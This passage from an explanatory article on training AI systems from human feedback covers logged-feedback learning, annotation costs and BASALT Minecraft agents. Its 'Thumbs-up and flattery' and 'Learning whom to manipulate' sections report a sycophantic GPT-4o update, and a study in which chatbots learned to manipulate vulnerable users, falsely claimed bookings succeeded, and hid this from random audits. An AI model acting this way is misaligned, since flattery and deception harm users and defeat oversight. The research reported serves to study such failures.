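| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

Making the poor translation more likely now lowers the score (second row), and making the good one more likely raises it (third row). But the self-normalised objective reaches its maximum as soon as the poor translation has a probability of zero, even if the good one is almost as unlikely (last row). If the log held a third translation with a reward of 0.9, its probability would also have to fall to zero to reach the maximum, because its reward isn't the highest in the log. The probability taken from these translations goes to others that nobody has judged, which may be worse. Lawrence and colleagues suggest stopping training early, when results on separate test sentences stop improving.

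### Filling the gaps with a reward model

A more thorough remedy is to estimate the rewards of the outputs that users never saw. The doubly robust objective, from earlier work on evaluating policies, uses a reward model for all outputs and corrects it wherever the log has a real reward. For instance, the model might predict 0.3 for "dicker Wald" and 0.9 for "dichter Wald". A system that chooses "dichter" 80% of the time would then earn 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The log shows that "dicker" really earns 0.2, which is 0.1 less than predicted, so the objective subtracts 0.2 × 0.1 and arrives at 0.76. (The version for deterministic logs also applies the self-normalisation, which the example leaves out.)

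The value of "dichter", on which nearly everything depends here, is still only the model's estimate, but that estimate may be good enough. In Lawrence and colleagues' first experiments, the reward model's predictions for individual TED sentences were off by about 15 BLEU points on average, but adding these predictions raised the gain on TED talks from 0.67 to 2.02 points. Human translations would have allowed a gain of 2.82. Logs from a system that deliberately varied its output led to a gain of 2.09, hardly more than the deterministic logs did.

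These results don't contradict the theorems, which show only that success can't be guaranteed, although the Heidelberg researchers write that their methods succeed in a setting that the literature had deemed impossible. The experimental conditions were also favorable. A program computed the rewards from human translations, and the system was of an older, statistical type with about a dozen adjustable weights, so whatever it learned from one sentence applied to all the others.

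Neural systems, which have millions of weights, gained much less. When Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the news part of the experiment with a neural translator, the self-normalised objective brought no improvement. The doubly robust objective added 0.65 points, while training on human translations added 4.93.

The logs were even less useful for predicting how good a new system would be. In 2017 Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 translations logged from an old system to estimate the BLEU score of a better one. The old system had sampled the translations at random, as the theory requires. Depending on the method and the type of text, the estimates were still off by 1 to 8 points. The better system was less than 3 points ahead of the old one, so a company couldn't have relied on most of these estimates to decide whether to switch.

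### How many hotels are there in Paris?

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, tested such methods with real people. Their semantic parser turns English questions into queries to OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. Few people can write such a query, and users can't judge the answers either, since they have no practical way to check, for example, that Paris has 951 hotels.

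The researchers therefore had a program translate each query back into a short form with statements, such as that the town is Paris and that the question asks for a number. Nine recruited users marked the statements as right or wrong, taking 16.4 seconds per form on average. The program then assigned each mark to the parts of the query behind the statement, so that learning could target the parts that were wrong. To imitate a real log, the researchers had only one person judge each query and had the system always output its most likely query.

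The users judged about 1,000 queries and found 531 of them entirely correct. The researchers also tried a larger log of 22,765 questions, with marks that a program computed from the correct queries. They had first trained the system on 2,000 questions with their correct queries, which gave it an F1 score of 57.45 out of 100. F1 combines the share of questions the system answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. The table lists the gains.

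| What the system learned from | About 1,000 human forms | 22,765 computed marks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fully correct queries, as models to copy | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One reward per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| One reward per query, reweighted | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| A mark for each part | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| A mark for each part, reweighted | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The gain from human feedback is real but small. Only the last method was significantly better than copying the correct queries, which is a strong baseline here for the same reason as at eBay. Marking the parts of a query separately helped because a query with one wrong part still contains useful information, whereas copying discards the whole query. Most of the improvement was in the labels the system chose. For example, when asked for the closest florist, the old system looked for retail land and the new one looked for a flower shop.

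It's less clear what the reweighting contributed. Dividing by the probabilities of the whole log after every small update would take too long with a neural network, so Lawrence and Riezler computed the denominator a few times per pass through the data and held it fixed in between. A fixed denominator is a constant, so it no longer makes outputs compete within an update. Its only remaining effect is to make the steps smaller as the logged outputs become more likely. They acknowledge that the shortcut loses its formal justification and defend it by its results. Their rewards were either 0 or 1, so the problem of the translation with a reward of 0.2 didn't arise.

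When the correct answers to the questions are available, the same kind of network can try many queries for each question and check every one. In the Heidelberg University post, Lawrence reports a gain of over 12 points from this method, compared with about 7 from the large log. Lawrence recommends logged feedback only where correct answers are impossible or too expensive to get.

### Thumbs-up and flattery

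Chatbots collect more feedback than eBay's title translator did, and their users know that they are judging the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that the clicks had probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

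The thumbs ratings seem to have shown clearly that people enjoy agreement, whereas eBay's star ratings were so noisy that the translator learned nothing from them. It is uncertain how much of the damage the thumbs ratings caused, because OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward.

Before the release, OpenAI also had warning signs from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured whether users liked the new model, so it could hardly have caught a fault that made the model more likeable.

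A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also leaves out users who didn't rate the response. If people who enjoy flattery are more likely to rate it than people who dislike it, most of the logged ratings can be positive even when most users disapprove, and collecting more ratings won't correct this bias.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also change the person who gives the feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and booking help. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive when that earned better feedback. One advised a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week, and some claimed a booking had gone through when it hadn't.

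Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. That makes the problem hard to find in a log. Someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

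The users in this study were language models, and the researchers had written the vulnerability into their instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that a model trained on feedback in the ordinary way will find such people if they exist, even if no one intends it to. Everitt's corrupt states were theoretical, but in this experiment the agent helps to bring about the false reward.

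### Replies and accepted code

Users often say in their next message what was wrong with an answer, and a reply such as "shorter, please, and without the jokes" is far more informative than a thumbs-down. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its original answer based on such replies, then trained it to prefer the rewritten version. They also used a person's earlier conversations to predict which answers that person would like. The trained models followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than the models they were compared with.

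In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues: A Lens to Understand Users But Noisy as a Learning Signal*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report less success. Using the content of users' replies improved a model on short test questions that researchers had written, but not on longer, more complicated ones from real users. They also found that the value of a reply depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. If the request was unclear, a complaint about the answer may reflect a misunderstanding.

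Programming tools have a simpler signal. The code editor Cursor suggests the next change to a program, and the user accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for staying silent. If a user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

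on average, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed if people worked as much as before. The improvement lay in sparing them suggestions they didn't want.

Cursor avoids the problem of the outdated log by releasing a new version, collecting reactions for an hour or two, and training on those before the next release. The feedback is therefore always about the current model's own suggestions. This requires an enormous number of users, and Cursor reported more than 400 million requests a day. It also requires a product in which a bad suggestion irritates the user only for a moment, so that the company can experiment. An accepted suggestion may still contain a bug that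 the programmer discovers a week later. And when the model withholds a suggestion, the log contains no evidence of whether the programmer would have welcomed it.

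## Measurements of what feedback costs and what it buys

A product like Cursor collects its users' reactions for almost nothing, but a company that wants better signals than clicks has to pay people for their time. A full correction takes longer than a quick marking, and whether it is worth the extra time depends on how much the system learns from it. Cost and improvement therefore have to be measured together.

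### A learner that chooses its feedback

In 2019 Kreutzer and Riezler built a translation system that tries to make this trade-off itself. For each German sentence that it translates into English, it has four options:

- ask the teacher for a full correction,
- ask the teacher to mark the correct words,
- train on its own translation without asking anyone,
- skip the sentence.

One objective covers all four. Training maximises

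f₁ log p(word 1) + f₂ log p(word 2) + …

For a correction, the words come from the corrected sentence and every f is 1. For a marking, f is 1 or 0 for each of the system's own words, as described earlier. In self-training, f is 1 for every word of the system's own translation, right or wrong. For a skipped sentence, every f is 0.

The simplest form of self-training soon makes a system overconfident and ruins its translations. Kreutzer and Riezler therefore made the task harder. The system first translates a sentence normally. Training then switches off random parts of its attention, the mechanism that links each new word to the relevant source words, and the system must reproduce its original translation.

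A second neural network, the regulator, reads the sentence and its translation and picks one of the options. After every batch of 32 sentences, the program measures how much the translator's BLEU score has risen on a separate set of 2,385 sentences. The regulator's reward is

improvement / (cost + 1)

The cost of a correction is the number of characters the teacher changes, and the cost of a marking is the number of words she clicks on. The other two options, one of which is self-training, cost nothing. The regulator's reward is the translator's improvement divided by the cost plus 1. The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also strongly affects the regulator's choices. A correction that costs 59 has to improve the translator 60 times as much as self-training does to earn the same reward, and a marking that costs 9 has to improve it 10 times as much.

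Those two costs come from three randomly selected examples in the paper, which illustrate how the regulator chose:

- **Cost 59, full correction.** The system had translated a sentence about creating images almost perfectly. The reference translation happened to use other words, such as "with those two properties" where the system had "through these two features".
- **Cost 9, marking.** In a sentence about a father hugging his daughter, the system had written that he "swallowed his arms around them". The teacher marked nine words of the sentence as correct, including "his arms around".
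- **Cost 0, self-training.** A woman reaches into her purse and hands someone a twenty. The system had written "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist", and then trained on that.

The best translation got the help that takes the most human effort, and the worst got none. Three examples prove little, but Kreutzer and Riezler reached a similar conclusion from the whole experiment. The regulator's choices didn't seem to depend on how difficult a sentence was. It behaved much like a simple rule that uses the option with the best record so far 75% of the time and picks one of the others at random the rest of the time. In effect it had learned what proportion of the time to use each option, perhaps because all 32 sentences in a batch share one measured improvement, which doesn't show which of them helped.

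### Up to 23 times cheaper

Kreutzer and Riezler adapted a general translator to TED talks. They report a gain of 0.6 BLEU from corrections alone, at a cost of 417,000 character edits, and gains of 0.4 to 0.5 from mixed strategies at up to 23 times lower cost. The detailed results on the test sentences differ slightly from this summary:

| Feedback | Gain in BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 0.76 | 417,000 |
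| Markings only | 0.26 | 32,000 |
| Self-training only | 0.49 | 0 |
| Corrections and markings | 0.43 | 88,000 |
| Corrections, markings and self-training | 0.39 | 18,000 |
| All four options | 0.39 | 68,000 |

The mixed strategies did not reach the best quality. The regulator's reward counts only the improvement after the current batch, so it favours low-cost feedback that helps immediately over feedback that helps later. Up to a total cost of about 80,000 to 120,000, the mixed strategies gave better quality for the same cost than corrections alone, and beyond that corrections alone did better.

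The third row counts against the whole idea, because self-training without any teacher did at least as well as every mixture. On these sentences, even the mixture that used the least human feedback took 18,000 edits and gained nothing over self-training. The regulator did better when the researchers used it, without retraining, to adapt the translator to literary books. The translator started at 14.19 BLEU and reached 15.00 with the mixture of corrections and markings, compared with 14.87 with corrections alone and 14.73 with self-training.

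These experiments used a program in place of a human teacher. The program derived the feedback from existing human translations and counted every difference from them as typing. A real teacher would probably have left the sentence about the images alone or changed a word or two, so the cost of 59 is an artefact of the reference translation. The regulator also needs 2,385 sentences translated by people to measure improvement. Kreutzer and Riezler counted self-training as free because they ignored the cost of computing. They concede that they may have overestimated the cost of corrections and underestimated that of self-training, and present the work as a pilot for studies with people.

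### Corrections and markings from ten students

Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) provided some of the missing human measurements by having ten students correct and mark translations of TED talks. Each student received €100 for about 300 sentences, which took two to four and a half hours.

Students needed 0.6 key presses and clicks per character for corrections and 0.03 for markings, a twentyfold difference, but correcting took only about five times as long. A student has to read and understand the sentence in either case. Because wages depend on time, a simulation that counts key presses and clicks exaggerates what a company would save by switching to markings. The paper concludes that markings took "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is far more than either figure supports.

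The students' feedback then served to adapt the translator, which started at 23.9 BLEU:

| Feedback | BLEU |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 corrections | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| About 1,000 markings | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |
| Markings, reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, since a fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as all the markings. For that effort, markings gained 0.7 points and corrections 0.2. Kreutzer and colleagues found markings more efficient once the students had spent about five and a half hours on them in total. Three bilingual raters, who compared a sample of the new translations with the old ones, slightly favored the results of corrections, judging 49.1% of the translations better after training on corrections and 43.0% better after training on markings.

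In the simulation, markings alone had gained only a third as much as corrections. One likely reason is that the program marked only the longest stretches of text that matched the reference, so it gave no credit to good translations that used different words. Training on the students' markings also used a better method, which penalised wrong words instead of ignoring them. The simulation thus seems to have underestimated both how much a model can learn from markings and how much effort they take to make.

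The students agreed with one another far less about markings (alpha 0.20) than about corrections (0.54), yet the system learned about as much from both. Reducing the markings to one score per sentence lowered the result by only 0.1 point, although the main advantage of markings is supposed to be that they show where the error is. The gains are small and measured against reference translations, so the comparison may not be sensitive enough to show how much the exact location helps.

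The students' preferences further complicate the choice between marking and correcting. When they could decide sentence by sentence, they marked 61.9% of the time, but afterwards 60% said they generally preferred correcting, even though marking gave them a higher hourly wage. Several chose corrections when a word was missing or in the wrong place, which a marking can't show.

### Waiting for the user to complain

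The timing of a request also affects how useful the answer is. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. The participants used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answer whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The question appeared after every third delivery for 21 of them, while the other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted.

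| | Asked by the system | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

People whom the system asked for feedback gave 76% more answers than those who volunteered it, but nearly all of those answers were approving. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 complaints per person when the system asked and 1.2 when people volunteered feedback. The volunteered answers also matched much more closely what people reported in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. A robot that has to learn when it makes people uneasy would probably learn more from the smaller set of volunteered answers.

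Coroiu and colleagues' measurements only partly support their conclusion that the system's questions produced more data without additional effort. People in both groups spent about as long on each answer, so giving more answers took more time in total. Reported mental load didn't differ reliably between the groups, but with so few people the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The comparison may also have put the system's questions at a disadvantage, because they always appeared just after a successful delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. Asking right after a near miss might have worked better. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that waits for volunteers would learn nothing from people like them. They didn't train a robot on the feedback, so the study measures how well it reflects people's feelings but not how much a robot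 would learn from it.

### What a careless rater is worth

If raters' errors are random, a rater who is wrong 10% of the time must supply 1.56 times as many labels as an error-free rater to reach the same certainty, and one who is wrong 30% of the time must supply 6.25 times as many. The second rater needs four times as many labels as the first, so she is worth hiring only if she charges less than a quarter as much per label.

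To compare the two translation systems described earlier, a company needs 313 labels per system from the careful rater or 1,250 from the careless one. At 40 cents and 10 cents per label, either option costs about €125 per system. If the careless rater charges only 8 cents, her labels cost €100 per system. Each label may also involve other expenses, such as producing the translation and running the website. If these add 4 cents to the 40-cent and 8-cent rates, the careful rater is cheaper, at €138 per system compared with €150.

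The same arithmetic makes AI judges look very attractive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a preference label at $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a human annotation service, not counting the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI. At those prices, an AI judge would be a better buy than a person who errs 10% of the time, even if the AI were wrong 38% of the time.

That holds only if its errors are random. If it consistently prefers fluent mistranslations, no discount makes up for this.

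### Asking only the useful questions

A company can also try to buy fewer labels instead of paying less for each one. In active learning, a program tries to ask only the questions whose answers could change what the learner does. Kreutzer and Riezler tested a standard version on the literary books, requesting corrections only for the sentences where the translation system's uncertainty was highest. Correcting half the sentences in each batch led to the same quality as correcting all of them. The mixtures of corrections and cheaper feedback did better than this, and at lower cost.

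Results with language models conflict on whether choosing which answers to compare reduces the number of labels needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs of answers expected to differ widely in quality, and reports comparable or better results with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such saving. Its experiments trained models to prefer the better of two answers, using the same number of labels in every run. One set of runs used random pairs. In the other, the program first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers that differed most by the model's estimate.

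The selected pairs produced no consistent improvement, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suspect that modern language models already produce such varied and relevant answers that random pairs are informative enough. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Melikidze and colleagues measured their saving against fixed datasets, whereas Oh and colleagues compared selection with random pairs from the model at its current stage of training, which are harder to beat.

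Selection did help preserve the general abilities of one small model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it to avoid harmful answers, some of the runs with random pairs badly damaged those abilities. Its accuracy on standard tests fell by about 10 percentage points on average, while the runs with selected pairs hardly changed it. The differences were much smaller with two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

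All the labels in these experiments came from reward models and versions of GPT-5, so there was no expensive human time to save. If an expert takes ten minutes over each answer, 20 times the computing may cost little by comparison, and asking even slightly fewer questions would save enough money to cover it. The experiments give little reason to expect that saving, but they tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

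### Scores instead of comparisons

Scoring outputs yields more pairs per judgement than comparing them two at a time, because each score can be compared with every other score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used this to train simulated robots in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*. The teacher gives each whole run a score from 0 to 10, and the program turns the scores into pairs for a Bradley–Terry model. It can form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs from 300 scores, but these contain much less information than 44,850 separate judgements, because one wrong score affects 299 pairs.

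To limit that damage, the program trains the reward model to make less certain predictions when two runs have similar scores. If one run scores half a point more than the other, the target is a 92% chance that the higher-scoring run is better. If the gap is five points, the target is 99%.

With a scripted teacher, the method matched or outperformed PEBBLE on four tasks with less than a third as many pieces of feedback. But PEBBLE learns from comparisons, each covering two 50-step clips, whereas each score covered a run of up to 300 steps. Three comparisons therefore show the teacher about as much behaviour as one score. If she has to watch everything at the same speed, giving scores instead of comparisons saves her little time.

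Liu and colleagues also tested the method with people, on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. The paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another, so the test shows little more than that the method can work with people. The interface probably helped, because it displayed four earlier runs with their scores for reference and let users revise those scores if their standards had shifted.

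### A few clean labels among many noisy ones

A company could also buy cheap labels for most outputs and careful ones for a small share. It can use the careful labels to find which kinds of output the cheaper raters get wrong, which it could not learn from any number of cheap labels.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply this to reward models that learn from yes/no judgements. They extend the correction for known error rates by letting the rates differ from answer to answer. Raters may hardly ever err when a chatbot schedules a meeting for the wrong time, and often when one answer is more practical and another more sympathetic. A small network estimates two rates for each answer x:

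- μ(x), the chance that raters call it bad although it is good,
- ν(x), the chance that they call it good although it is bad.

The corrected value of a label r, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", is

(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

With error rates of 10%, a "good" counts as 1.125 and a "bad" as −0.125, much closer to 1 and 0 than with error rates of 30%.

The program finds the rates by comparing the corrected labels with the clean ones. It matches the two sets so that, as far as possible, matched answers are similar in content and have the same label. Training then adjusts the rates to improve the match. If raters keep approving answers that resemble ones an expert has rejected, the estimate of ν for such answers rises.

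Pan and colleagues tested the method on three collections of rated chatbot answers, with 5% clean labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model predicts. R² is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
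| Best rival without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Allowing for different error rates clearly matters, but the clean labels seem to matter less, since the best method without them comes within 0.03 to 0.06 of CleanRM.

The results also don't show that clean labels save money. Suppose a careful label costs ten times as much as a quick one. Labeling 10,000 answers, 5% of them carefully, would then cost as much as 14,500 quick labels. The extra money could instead buy 4,500 more quick labels, and the experiments don't test which purchase would be better.

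The noise was also artificial. A program flipped some of the labels in each collection at rates that depended on the answer. This is more realistic than flipping labels at random, and it includes the kind of error that misled the company in the theoretical example. But the researchers treated the original labels as correct. In practice, an expert may miss something that ordinary users notice, as the bilingual annotators may have done with the bean seeds, and the program would then treat the users' valid complaints as errors and change them.

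### Combining kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues argue that learning systems should accept many kinds of feedback, because people naturally mix them. Someone teaching a household robot might show it where the cups go and then comment on how it handles them. A translator might mark one sentence and rewrite the next.

One way to use a mixture is to have a person start a correction and a machine finish it. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), people marked wrongly translated terms, and the language model that had produced the translations was told to correct them. Without markings, it treated its own translations as correct and left them alone. When the prompt included the markings, along with similar examples from earlier work, it changed twice as many of the marked words, and human evaluators found nearly 70% of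 the changes correct. Marking an error is quick and the model does most of the typing, but someone still has to catch the incorrect changes.

A company that pays for several kinds of feedback also has to divide its budget among them. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines the split between example answers for supervised training and judgements for reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best result, and the range was wider for larger models. A good split for a small model also worked for a large one, so a company can find a reasonable ratio with cheap experiments on small models. This fits the behaviour of the 2019 regulator, which could decide sentence by sentence but ended up close to a fixed ratio.

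### Dividing the work between people and AI

Human labels still cost much more than AI labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for training programs to detect hate speech on TikTok, an ordinary supervised learning task. With one of the four language models tested, human labels cost $316 and led to an F1 score of 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same number of AI labels cost $4 and led to 0.760, and 25,000 AI labels cost $29 and led to 0.771. AI labels did better than human labels with three of the four models and worse with the fourth. Choosing posts deliberately rather than at random made little difference, whether people or an AI labeled them.

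An AI can estimate a group's average opinion more accurately than a survey of very few members, because one person's opinion is a poor guide to the average when members disagree. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that a single AI estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own answers.

This advantage disappears as the number of people grows, because averaging reduces the effect of their individual deviations, but asking the AI twenty times does not reduce its bias.

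Most current proposals let an AI label everything and send only doubtful cases to people:

- *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on the AI's labels and uses its predictions to find the items that the AI probably got wrong. People then label only those.
- Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, divide items by uncertainty among a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. On common benchmarks this cut the cost of labelling by 78.5% while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit.
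- In *ACT as Human* (2025), the AI criticises its own labels and people check the suspicious ones. If it gets 15% of labels wrong, people would ideally check exactly that 15%, but the criticism misses some errors. An extra 10% of human checking nearly closed the resulting gap in performance on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

How much these methods save depends on whether the AI is uncertain about the labels it gets wrong. An AI judge that confidently approves fluent mistranslations won't send them to a person for checking. To find out how often this happens, a company must have people check some of the confident labels too, which reduces the saving.

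People who check AI labels may also not judge them independently. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes earlier findings that annotators who saw an AI's suggestion felt more confident and tended to defer to it, but worked no faster. The paper's remedy is to show annotators two conflicting AI outputs, so they can't simply accept what is on the screen.

Even people who never see the AI's label may share its mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. In that case, a company that stops checking whenever the two agree pays for a second opinion that gives it no new information. *JABER* (2026) addresses this with a procedure that starts from an existing label and chooses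 each further check by how much it should reduce the expected loss, taking into account that the annotators may share a bias.

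## Tests of whether success in games carries over

Riezler warns that success in games may not carry over to learning from people, because games have two advantages. Software can restart a game at any moment, and it computes an exact reward. Cases with only one of these advantages can show which matters more.

| | A program computes the reward | People or AI models judge |
|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated worlds | Go, Atari | Building in Minecraft, errands in a simulated house |
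| Outside games | Mathematics, code with tests | Chatbots, real robots, desktop software |

### Minecraft without a score

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a landscape of blocks, gather materials and build. It sets no fixed goal, so researchers can add a reward or leave it out. A contest called MineRL Diamond supplies one. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed a sister contest in the same game, with tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward function. An agent had to do one of the following:

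- find a cave without digging,
- make a beautiful waterfall and move to a spot with a scenic view of it,
- build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village,
- build a new house in the style of the village and give a short tour of it.

People watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system similar to those used in chess turned their choices into scores. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks, and each team could also use up to ten hours of live human feedback.

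Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that about 300 people registered for the contest and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. None of the top teams used the live feedback. The winning team, KAIROS, wrote scripts for many of the steps and trained a network on about 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise caves, animals and other features.

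The third-placed team, NotYourRL, did train a reward model, but had no time to collect human judgements, so it generated comparisons by rule. The rules ranked a human's clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random player's, and late clips above early ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its entry. A model can reach such accuracy by distinguishing skilled play from clumsy play, but an agent can't learn how to build a waterfall from that distinction alone.

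In 2022 the teams started from VPT, a model OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos and that could already navigate the game. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 63 teams and 3,049 usable comparisons by 65 crowd workers. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
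| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
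| Random player | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won with scripts and image detectors, and built its house from hard-coded sequences of moves. UniTeam searched the human recordings for a situation similar to the current one and copied what the person had done. KAIROS this time learned from people's preferences between clips as well as from demonstrations, and KABasalt aimed to learn a reward model. Both finished slightly below the baseline that only copied demonstrations.

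This is weak evidence against learning from preferences. The judges called 28% to 44% of the comparisons a draw, depending on the task, so small differences mean little. Each team had four days of computing on one graphics card, and KABasalt struggled with incompatible software. For comparison, OpenAI had used a hand-written reward to train a version of VPT for about 230,000 hours of play, and one of the VPT models found diamonds in 20% of its attempts.

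The contests also showed that rewards help developers judge changes to their programs. Without a score, the participants had trouble telling whether a change had helped, whereas someone who programs a Go player gets that information every time the program plays. The public leaderboard in 2021 had too few judgements to guide the participants, and Shah and colleagues found that its ranking was completely different from the final one.

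In *BEDD*, a follow-up analysis of the judges' answers, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but did badly at choosing a location and taking the picture. A program that rewarded running water would have been easy to write, but it would have missed these weaknesses and rated GoUp too highly.

Agents have since improved without using a reward. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, trained a video model on 2,946 hours of Minecraft footage and then on recordings of the BASALT tasks. The model generates the next frames of an expert's play from the agent's current view. A second network predicts the key presses and mouse movements that would produce those frames. This network starts untrained and learns from the agent's own attempts, including failed ones, because each attempt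 records which frame actually followed each action. After five hours of practice, the agent found caves and made waterfalls more often than any competing agent, and across the tasks it beat every method that didn't rely on hand-written rules.

Ryu and colleagues measured success rates instead of having people compare videos, so the table above leaves out their agent, and their results don't show whether its waterfalls are beautiful. The agent's progress came from demonstrations, which Riezler hoped learning from feedback would make unnecessary. Video without a record of the key presses is at least easier to collect than demonstrations that include one.

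### Five million marks in a simulated house

DeepMind had more success with human feedback in a simulated world, using far more of it. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) placed agents in a three-dimensional house where a person could ask them questions or give them errands, such as putting a tissue roll in the bath. The agents first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when an agent made progress or a mistake. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 30,000 hours of play.

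Two recordings with different errands are hard to compare, so the researchers compared moments within one recording. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the later one counted as preferred, and after a mistake the earlier one did. A reward model learned a value U for each moment from these preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent's reward for a step was the change in that value:

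r = U(after the step) − U(before the step)

This protects the agent from one of the traps described earlier. If picking up the tissue roll raises U by 2, dropping it lowers U by 2, so the agent earns no net bonus by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. The bonus works like potential shaping, except that people's marks determine the potential.

In live sessions, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, about 93% of human players' success rate in the same role. For tower building, the researchers collected new feedback on the improved agent and trained it again. After two rounds, it scored higher than people did.

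The researchers also trained agents on exact, scripted rewards for six simple tasks, such as placing one object next to another. These agents did well on the six tasks, which were a narrow version of the goal, but poorly with people, whose requests were more varied. Agents trained on human judgements of the goal itself did better with people, even though those judgements were inexact.

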